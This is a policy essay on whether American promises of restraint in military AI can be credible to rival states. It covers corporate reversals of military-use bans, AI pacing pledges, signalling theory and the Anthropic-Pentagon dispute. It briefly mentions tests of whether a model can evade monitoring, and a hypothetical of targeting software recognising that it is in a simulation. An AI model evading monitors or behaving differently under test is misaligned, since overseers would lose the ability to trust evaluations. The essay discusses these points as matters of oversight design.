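The gain from letting drones choose their own targets is limited. Patell and Guest consider a much harder case, in which AI gives the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. They are unsure whether such a lead is possible, but they think rivals might fear it enough to attack before the United States obtained it. To prevent this, the United States would have to promise convincingly not to use the lead to threaten the rivals' survival.

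Such a promise faces what Patell and Guest call the *power-shift problem*: it has to hold after the balance of power has changed, when the gain from breaking it may be enormous and the penalty much smaller. American voters might forgive a president who deceived an adversary and won. Foreign governments normally punish a cheat in later dealings, but a country that no longer needed them could ignore this. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since Americans might rather simply outgrow their rivals than rule them as tyrants, but they doubt this would be enough.

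Spending money in advance would not make the promise more credible. Money already spent is gone whether a government keeps its promise or breaks it, but spending it can sometimes show good intentions, because an honest government may be willing to pay more than a dishonest one. When a decisive advantage is at stake, however, the dishonest government would pay more. Suppose the United States would lose 5 from an attack, and an aggressive American government would value dominating its rivals at 20. A peaceful government would pay up to 5 to avoid the attack, while the aggressive one would pay up to 25, because avoiding the attack would also let it dominate others later. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the peaceful one.

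Deposits are more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If the United States broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. With an ordinary deposit, a government can wait until it gets its money back and then cheat, and this arrangement avoids that weakness. But a deposit large enough to matter might be politically impossible, and a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be strong enough to take its chips back. The host could reduce that danger by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack, so that the United States would have to strike both countries at once. Patell and Guest think the US government is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

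They also describe a *type-shift problem*, which is that a government's intentions can change. Elections replace leaders, and the prospect of overwhelming power may change those who remain. Suppose a rival would lose *c* by fighting now and *V* if the United States later came to dominate it. If *p* is the probability that a peaceful American government will turn aggressive, waiting makes sense only while *p* × *V* is no greater than *c*. If domination were 20 times as bad as war, fighting would look better whenever that probability exceeded 5 per cent.

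This calculation assumes that the changed government would break its promise. If the penalty for breaking it exceeded even an aggressive government's gain, the change in intentions would not matter. The type-shift problem is therefore most serious for promises that rely on current leaders' good character, or on penalties too small to restrain more ambitious successors. Suppliers can change too. A company that would withdraw from a contract today might in five years have new owners who would not object.

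Patell and Guest still think restraint could work, because a real rival would be uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to obtain one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival put these chances at 50, 40 and 50 per cent, each assuming the ones before it, the overall chance of such a threat would be 10 per cent, above the 5 per cent threshold for attacking. Measures that cut the last figure to 20 per cent would lower the overall chance to 4 per cent, making waiting the better choice. The rival might also expect to catch up, in which case the promise would only have to hold until then.

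Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures that would be too weak alone, including regular talks, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. Some measures could backfire. They warn that a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons might lead rivals to suspect that Washington knew of new AI capabilities. Rivals might then think the United States more likely to gain a decisive advantage, even though the new rules made it seem less likely to misuse one.

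## How well companies have kept their own promises

If voters rarely punish a government for dropping a promise of restraint, much of the restraint has to come from its suppliers, and a rival needs to know how long suppliers' own rules tend to last. Google, OpenAI and Meta all once prohibited military uses of their AI, although the US government had made no matching promise. By February 2025 all three had relaxed their rules.

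### Three bans on military use

Google's ban grew out of Project Maven. In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the programme, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided to let the contract lapse, and in June it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The ban never covered all military work. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google would still help the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

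On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Its new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights, which does not rule out weapons. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Shares in Google's parent company fell by about 7 per cent the next day, but the company had also just reported disappointing cloud sales. Around 300 staff at Google's London AI laboratory later tried to join a union, partly because of the change, according to the Financial Times. Five months after deleting the list, Google won one of the Pentagon's $200 million awards.

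OpenAI changed its rules with less publicity. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new policy still forbade customers to "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept, an American news site, noticed the change. OpenAI said that it had wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency to secure open-source software. It suffered no obvious penalty. Some employees objected in December 2024, when OpenAI agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, but the Pentagon made its award to OpenAI within months.

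Meta's terms for Llama prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that Chinese military researchers had used the model anyway, to build a tool called ChatBIT. Three days later, Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, but kept the prohibition for everyone else. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that America and its allies would benefit if American open models outdid Chinese ones. Meta faced no visible penalty for the change. The Reuters report probably didn't cause the decision, since Meta could hardly have lined up more than a dozen partners in three days. But the report made the ban look pointless, because the ban had restrained only people who were inclined to obey it.

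None of these companies is known to have broken its rule in secret. Each rewrote its rule, as it had always been free to do, and foreign officials could read the new version. An open change is better than a hidden breach because it gives rival governments some warning. But because companies can change their usage policies, a rival government can learn from them only what a company allows today. Google dropped its ban after more than six years, when military work had become more attractive and its main competitors had already relaxed their own rules. A war could make military work even more attractive.

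### Scores for the White House commitments

Three reversals are a small sample. A broader test is whether AI companies have kept the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 of them in 2023 and from Apple a year later. None of the commitments restricts military use, but one is to protect unreleased model weights from theft, which matters here because a foreign army that stole the weights could ignore any promise their developer had made.

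*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

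The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Palantir and Scale AI, which both do a lot of military work, scored 37 per cent each, and Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but with 11 zeros and a top score of 66.7, it cannot be higher than 20.8.)

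These figures measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company that guards its weights well may have good reason not to publish the details, so a zero can mean secrecy rather than neglect. Elsewhere the scoring is generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Every company earned points for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Wang and colleagues can't say how much the commitments changed the companies' behaviour, and the White House set up no system to find out.

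A rival's intelligence service would face much the same problem with a promise about military AI. If OpenAI and Palantir both promised to keep an officer in control of every strike, the service might learn from their published documents which company described its safeguards more fully, but perhaps not which had better safeguards.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic scored well on the White House commitments, but it has weakened one of its best-known promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards it should have in place before it trains or releases more capable models. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had in place. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, made any delay depend on Anthropic believing both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe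 was significant.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The new version also promised regular public reports on risk. But Anthropic itself judges whether it is in the lead and whether the risk is significant, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken the new promise. In the same month, the company refused to give up its two limits on military use, despite heavy pressure from the Pentagon. A developer's decision to drop one promise therefore does not reliably predict what it will do about another.

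There is a reasonable defence of such changes. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares companies' safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. Nobody yet knows how to measure many AI risks, and learning how might take decades, so a company that waited for a perfect rule would have none in the meantime. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon after writing this, suggests that critics should focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed.

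A developer that promised to check its targeting software on 100 simulated battles and then found that the software could recognise a simulation should change the test. Google's reversal is harder to defend in this way, because the company said only that the world had become more competitive, not that its ban on weapons had proved unworkable. Anthropic's change falls in between, since it added reports but loosened the requirement to stop. Even when revisions are justified, a rival that expects a promise to change every year or two will not plan its defences around it.

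### The slowdown pledges of 2026

Nine months after loosening its promise to pause, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Pressure to do so had been building since July, when 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. In their letter, which the blogger Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with AI's capabilities.

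The announcement of 30 November was more concrete. Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic might extend it if safety work went too slowly. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the company was also moving well over 100 people towards security, alignment and monitoring. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable.

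Delaying a big training run by six weeks may postpone dangerous capabilities very little, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the median postponement as two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day rule would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its result does not independently support that model.

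Even so, the delay could be a costly signal if it set Anthropic back against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. If investors reward promises of caution, a reckless company also has a reason to make them. The rise is weak evidence that investors do so, though, because a major index was adding Anthropic the same day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

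That detail comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post whose main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the new one. But the post also mentions that Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the prospectus is better evidence of a real delay than Amodei's essay, though it does not prove that safety was the only motive. Once the six weeks are over, the delay will do nothing to stop Anthropic from speeding up.

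Outside evaluators could help check whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic has offered six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, though Anthropic decides how much METR sees. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but thinks AI companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

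### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is a proposal for shared standards, and OpenAI has not yet promised to follow them.

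Any such limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity*, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers often use its logarithm, the *pretraining loss*, where lower means better prediction. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him accepting that they give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. The disclosure therefore put OpenAI at some disadvantage, which a general statement about human control would not have done.

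In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures, but doubted that pretraining loss could serve as a limit by itself. This loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability score combines many tests, and higher is better.

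| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to train any model with a loss below 0.89, they would have had to hold back GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also expects developers to game any single measure, and to rely more on reinforcement learning if only pretraining has a limit. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and independent auditors working within the companies.

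Kaplan's case against using loss alone is persuasive, but his alternative, a set of tests, would be harder for a foreign government to follow. Two governments could write a single number for loss into an agreement, whereas the tests require judgement, and the people best placed to judge would be working inside the companies. A rival could not tell from either approach whether an army was using the finished model to choose targets.

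### What a rival should infer from a company's slowdown

While the companies were talking about slowing down, Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also told reporters that month that the United States would not slow down. On 29 September, executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside evaluation and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, in Hindustan Times, explains that it is voluntary and nobody can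 enforce it in court. Palantir's leaders attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

An official in Beijing should therefore take Anthropic's delay as a sign that the company's leaders worry enough about losing control of AI to give up some time, and that they might support a government that wanted to slow down. The delay is almost no evidence of whether the Pentagon will use AI with restraint, because it concerns how fast Anthropic builds its next model, and the American military can keep using existing models or other companies' models in the meantime.

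The delay isn't a concession to China either. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If American companies held back new models before release, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and might fall further behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind now, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A suspicious official could reasonably conclude that America gives up very little through some forms of restraint.

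The better argument for acting alone is that others may follow. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says Anthropic encourages new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. Some evidence suggests this works. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that after Amodei promised in September to let in outside evaluators with employee-like access, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Within weeks, the White House accord called for independent outside evaluation across the industry, which made the practice a shared standard, at least on paper.

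Companies also copy each other when they weaken their promises. OpenAI, Meta and Google all loosened their military rules within 13 months, and each change made the remaining bans look harder to keep. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he is asking for laws that would bind Anthropic. That is more reassuring than a promise the company could withdraw, although Congress would still have to pass the laws.

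### When the government asks for restraint

The US government has not opposed every kind of restraint. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, announced that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some encryption systems. The NSA and two other agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the government's advice to move to newer encryption standards, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

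The New York Times then reported that the NSA had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) likened the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

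The episode complicates Trump's line about brakes, since part of the government apparently wanted to stop some AI research. It also shows that private restraint is hard to interpret. Chinese officials could see a small team working with the NSA as an effort to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, or as an effort to keep it for American spies. The companies' statement does little to show which is right, because they would have reason to issue it in either case.

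The NSA's public warning is more informative. If foreign governments and banks follow the advice and replace their vulnerable encryption, the agency will lose chances to read their messages. An agency that only wanted to exploit the discoveries would have been wiser to keep quiet. Still, Chinese officials don't know what the companies found, and the NSA may have warned about one weakness while keeping another secret.

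## When a company's agreement makes a government more believable

A supplier's endorsement of its government's promise about military AI can be as uninformative as OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement on cryptography. A rival learns something from the endorsement only if the supplier would have been less likely to endorse a false promise. Political scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1990s, but with opposition parties instead of companies and threats of war instead of promises of restraint.

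### Opposition parties in a crisis

Schultz argues in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) that the freedom to dissent makes some of a government's threats more believable, though he accepts that dissent can also undermine a threat. The political scientist Quincy Wright had earlier thought that democracies were at a disadvantage against autocracies, because domestic critics can cast doubt on a government's willingness to fight, while autocrats can hide their divisions.

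A government in a crisis has good reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight. Schultz adds an opposition party that wants to win the next election and knows roughly as much as the government about the likely war. If the party expects an unpopular war, it gains by opposing the threat, since it can blame the government afterwards. It gains by supporting the threat if it expects an easy success, because the government then can't take all the credit. The party therefore has little reason to help the government bluff.

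A foreign government can therefore learn from both. *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz 1998) presents a formal model in which the government and the opposition party each declare openly whether they support using force. The rival revises its beliefs after hearing both, and voters later judge the parties by the results. Adding the opposition party to the model makes war less likely, because the rival is less often wrong about whether the government will fight. *Politics at the Water's Edge* (Ramsay 2004) also uses a model to show how domestic opposition can reveal a government's private information to a rival.

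Schultz argues that governments make fewer empty threats when they expect public dissent, which he calls the restraining effect. He also describes a confirmatory effect, in which a threat becomes more credible when the opposition supports it, because the opposition could have withheld its support. An autocrat can arrange a unanimous vote in parliament, but foreigners learn little from it because the members had no choice.

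Schultz tested these ideas on about 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984. He estimated that becoming democratic, with everything else unchanged, would make a state a third to a half less likely to start a crisis by threatening force. When democracies started one, their targets were roughly 30 per cent less likely to respond with military action. He also examined 56 cases in which a state tried to deter an attack on another state it was protecting. Democratic defenders generally did better, especially when all the major opposition parties backed the threat.

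In the crises over South Africa in 1899, the Rhineland in 1936, Suez in 1956 and Rhodesia in 1965, British ministers believed that public opposition to using force would make it hard to issue credible threats. Schultz also found evidence that the rival governments were watching British politics and drew the same conclusion.

### Doubts about the evidence

Most of the statistics compare democracies with other states, rather than threats the opposition supported with threats it opposed. *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) at least tests two explanations against each other. Targets should resist democratic threats more often if democracy mainly makes war politically risky for leaders, because they doubt that the leaders will fight, and less often if it mainly reveals what leaders intend.

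In 1,654 disputes from 1816 to 1980, targets resisted democracies almost 25 per cent less often. This effect was about as large as that of being a major rather than a minor power, but it was statistically significant only when Schultz left out disputes during the two world wars. Countries with competitive elections also tend to have a free press, so the result can't show that opposition parties were responsible.

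Downes and Sechser (2012) make a more damaging criticism in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*. They found that the data sets researchers normally use contain few threats of any kind, let alone successful democratic ones, and don't properly measure whether a threat worked. When they used a data set designed for the purpose, democracies' threats succeeded no more often than other states'.

That result undermines the claim that democracies in general are more credible, but it doesn't show whether an opposition party's support makes a particular threat more believable. The 56 deterrence cases are more relevant to that question, but the sample is small, and parties may prefer to support threats that would have worked anyway. Schultz's reasoning about freely given support is therefore stronger than his evidence that such support changes what rivals do.

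*Politically Motivated Opposition to War* (Levy and Mabe, 2004) questions this reasoning's assumption that the opposition knows as much as the government. It also notes that the public often rallies behind its leaders in a crisis. If oppositions always joined in, a rival country would learn nothing from their support. Schultz replies that these surges of support tend to fade and are smaller when the opposition objects.

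An opposition may also object to a war it expects its country to win. In July 1914, the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, at first opposed war with Serbia, partly because he feared that victory would strengthen Vienna at Hungary's expense. A foreign government that took his opposition as a prediction of defeat would have misread it. Rivals can make the same mistake when a company refuses military work for reasons of its own.

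Foreigners also have to hear the dissent. Potter and Baum, who studied 35 years of military disputes, argue that voters learn of foreign policy blunders only if a country has both a robust opposition and widespread access to the media. Much of what an AI supplier says to a defence ministry is secret, so a developer could object to a clause in a classified contract for months without a rival country finding out.

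### How a supplier differs from an opposition party

An AI supplier has something like an opposition party's inside knowledge. An integrator knows, for example, whether a ministry has asked it for a drone that can fire without an officer's approval. A false promise could also damage a supplier's own interests, such as keeping its staff and selling to customers abroad.

An opposition party may gain votes by exposing a government's bluff, but a supplier that exposes a false promise may lose a contract with that government. Endorsing the promise is usually easier for the supplier, so a rival government should give its endorsement less weight than an opposition party's support.

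An endorsement can be informative even when the endorser got something in return for it. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), study how American presidents win approval for arms control treaties. Most senators don't know whether the other country will comply, but a few defence specialists are better informed. A president can offer a specialist something in return for support, such as more spending on other weapons. In the model, the specialist's endorsement is credible even to senators who know about the bargain, as long as the specialist is hawkish enough.

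A suitable endorser for a promise of restraint would be a company that strongly dislikes endorsing false promises. Suppose endorsing one would eventually cost a developer 30 in lost staff and customers. If the contract on offer is worth 10, the developer will endorse only a promise it believes, but if the contract is worth 50, it will endorse any promise. A rival that knows the contract is worth 50 can therefore ignore the endorsement.

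The concessions a government makes to win support for a promise may worry a rival. Barack Obama won approval for the New START treaty with Russia by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. A ministry might similarly win a developer's support for a promise to require human approval of strikes by giving it a large contract for other military AI. The promise would be more believable, but the rival would have more to fear from the weapons the promise didn't cover.

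Schultz's work also concerns threats, in which governments exaggerate their willingness to fight. Yoder explains that in reassurance, a hostile government pretends to be friendlier than it is. The opposition parties Schultz studied confirmed that their governments would use force, not that they would hold back, so his percentages don't apply to promises about AI.

### An example with numbers

An invented case shows how much a company's response could matter. A government promises that an officer will approve every strike on a person. An official in a rival country thinks there is a 50% chance that the government is sincere, meaning it intends to keep the promise. A sincere government would make this promise with probability 0.95, and an insincere one with probability 0.80, because the promise sounds good and is easy to make.

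Suppose there were 2,000 governments like this one, half of them sincere. Of the 1,000 sincere governments, 950 would make the promise, and so would 800 of the 1,000 insincere ones. A government that makes the promise is therefore sincere with probability 950 ÷ 1,750, or 54 per cent, so the announcement should raise the official's confidence by only four percentage points, from 50 per cent.

Now suppose, for simplicity, that the government's main AI supplier must either endorse the promise or publicly dissent. The supplier is an *independent company*, meaning it could refuse or contradict its government and survive. It endorses a sincere promise with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.3, perhaps because the government has deceived it or the contract is tempting. It would then endorse 855 of the 950 sincere promises and 240 of the 800 insincere ones. An endorsement therefore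 raises the official's belief that the promise is sincere to 855 ÷ 1,095, or 78 per cent.

The endorsement's effect depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The company is three times as likely to endorse the promise if it is sincere as if it is not, so the endorsement triples the odds of sincerity. A company that endorses whatever its government says is equally likely to endorse a sincere or an insincere promise, so its agreement leaves the official's estimate of sincerity at 54 per cent. CSET's claim about compatible messages therefore holds only for companies that might have sent a different message.

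| Company's response | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Rival's belief that the government is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response yet | n/a | n/a | 54% |
| Independent company endorses | 0.9 | 0.3 | 78% |
| Company that always endorses does so | 1 | 1 | 54% |
| Independent company dissents | 0.1 | 0.7 | 15% |
| Company dissents, apparently for mostly commercial reasons | 0.3 | 0.4 | 47% |

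The independent company is seven times as likely to dissent from an insincere promise as from a sincere one, and its dissent cuts the official's belief in the promise to about 15 per cent. A government can't benefit from an independent endorsement without this risk, because if the company's agreement would raise a rival's confidence, its refusal must lower it.

The official may instead think that the company objects mostly because of money. If the company would dissent from a sincere promise with probability 0.3 and from an insincere one with probability 0.4, its dissent lowers the official's belief that the promise is sincere only to 47 per cent. But the same suspicion also makes its endorsement weaker evidence. The company would endorse a sincere promise with probability 0.7 and an insincere one with probability 0.6, so its endorsement would raise that belief only to 58 per cent.

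Schultz's restraining effect could make the company useful even before it responds, because an insincere government that fears public contradiction may not make the promise. If this fear cut the probability that an insincere government makes the promise from 0.80 to 0.40, the announcement alone would raise the official's belief to 70 per cent, and an independent endorsement would then raise it to 88 per cent.

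### Knowledge, freedom and a rival's suspicions

These figures assume that the company can tell a sincere promise from an insincere one. A company that knew nothing about the government's plans might endorse 60 per cent of promises of either kind, and its support would not make a promise more believable. Suppliers are likely to know more about equipment than about the government's intentions. An integrator knows whether its software can skip the officer's approval, but probably not whether a general plans to use that option in a war. Its endorsement is therefore better evidence that the weapons work as promised than that commanders will use them as promised.

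The company must also be able to refuse. A legal right to say no may not be enough if the government provides most of the company's income or can ruin its other business. An American developer with hundreds of millions of civilian users can refuse more easily than a small drone maker with one military customer. In China, even a supplier that knew everything about a weapon could add little credibility to a promise by endorsing it if the law would compel the supplier to cooperate anyway.

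A company's endorsement adds little if the rival thinks the company could not refuse, even if it could. Suppose the official believes there is an even chance that the supplier had to endorse the promise. The probability of an endorsement is then 0.95 if the promise is sincere and 0.65 if it is not, so an endorsement raises the official's belief that the promise is sincere to 63 per cent rather than 78.

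A government that appears to control its companies gains less credibility from their support but loses just as much when one of them objects, because a company under its control would not have objected. If the official believes that the disagreement is genuine, belief in the government's promise still falls to about 15 per cent.

American companies may well face this suspicion in China. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 finding by Xiao about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. An earlier public refusal would help show that a company is independent, although the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic in 2026 also made refusal look risky.

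### When several companies agree

A government can strengthen its promise by collecting more endorsements if the companies decide separately. If a second company had the same probabilities as the first and decided separately, its support would raise the official's belief from 78 to 91 per cent. If it followed the first company, belief should stay at 78 per cent.

The problem is worse when both companies want the rival to believe the same thing. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) analyses cheap talk by two advisers who both know the truth. They speak publicly, one after the other, and everyone knows which way each wants to push the decision maker.

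A single biased adviser can convey only rough information. Suppose a government's true restraint lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The rival wants to estimate it accurately, but the supplier wants the estimate to be 0.025 too high. The supplier can't credibly report an exact figure because it would always be tempted to add a little. In the standard version of the model, the most it can convey is whether the truth lies below 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.3, between 0.3 and 0.6, or above 0.6. The ranges widen towards the top, so reports of greater restraint are less precise.

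A second supplier might want the estimate to be about 0.11 too high. Krishna and Morgan prove that consulting two advisers with biases in the same direction is never better than consulting the less biased one alone. A joint endorsement from several companies hoping for defence contracts may therefore be worth no more than the endorsement of the one that needs the money least. However, the advisers in the model know exactly the same things. In practice, a second company could add information if it knew different facts, as a cloud host and an integrator might.

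Advisers with opposite biases are more useful. A supplier might want the rival to trust the government, while a campaign group opposed to military AI wants the rival to doubt it. If even the campaign group accepts that the new drones can't fire without approval, the rival has good reason to believe it. Krishna and Morgan find that consulting both sides always helps unless both advisers are extremists or an extremist speaks last. The rival learns as little from an activist who would condemn any military system as from a contractor who would praise any.

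Critics can also mislead. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study sources that face worse consequences for bigger lies. Adding a source with the opposite bias helps the listener if the consequences of lying are severe enough for that source. Otherwise, the new source may limit the original source's exaggerations while adding its own. An auditor that could lose its licence for a false report would be a better check on a supplier than an anonymous social media account.

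A second source matters less when the first can prove what it says. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competing sources if the information is verifiable. A rival could ask for complete test records and assume the worst about any that were missing. But armies have honest reasons to keep test records secret, so missing records would be poor evidence of bad faith.

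### When a refusal makes the promise harder to break

In Schultz's model, the opposition can object to a war but can't prevent it. A supplier may have more power, because a government that wants to break its promise may need the supplier's help. If an integrator refuses to build drones that fire without approval, its refusal both suggests that the government wanted them and makes them harder to get.

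Suppose the integrator's public dissent has cut the official's estimate of the chance that the government is sincere to 15 per cent. The official also thinks that, without this integrator, an insincere government has a 60 per cent chance of being unable to build the drones before the next war. The chance that the promise will hold is then 15 per cent plus 60 per cent of the remaining 85, or 66 per cent. This is higher than the 54 per cent chance based on the announcement alone, assuming that an insincere government with a willing supplier would certainly have broken its word.

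If other companies could quickly do the work, and the chance of blocking the drones were only 20 per cent, the figure would fall to 32 per cent. The same dispute can make a rival more or less confident, depending on how easily the government can replace the company.

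## When a company refuses its government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a contract term that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for anything the law allows. The Pentagon could have simply bought from its other suppliers, but it declared Anthropic a national security risk. The dispute shows how much a rival can learn from a refusal, how little a refusal may restrain a government that has other suppliers, and how much it can harm the company.

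The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains much of the record. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. The two sides disputed few of the basic facts.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets by itself. At first, the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and then gave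 it one of the $200 million awards of July 2025.

In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon made the demand, which also covered contractors and subcontractors, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

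A military operation that month caused more friction. Press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identified it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and main negotiator, complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's role in an operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

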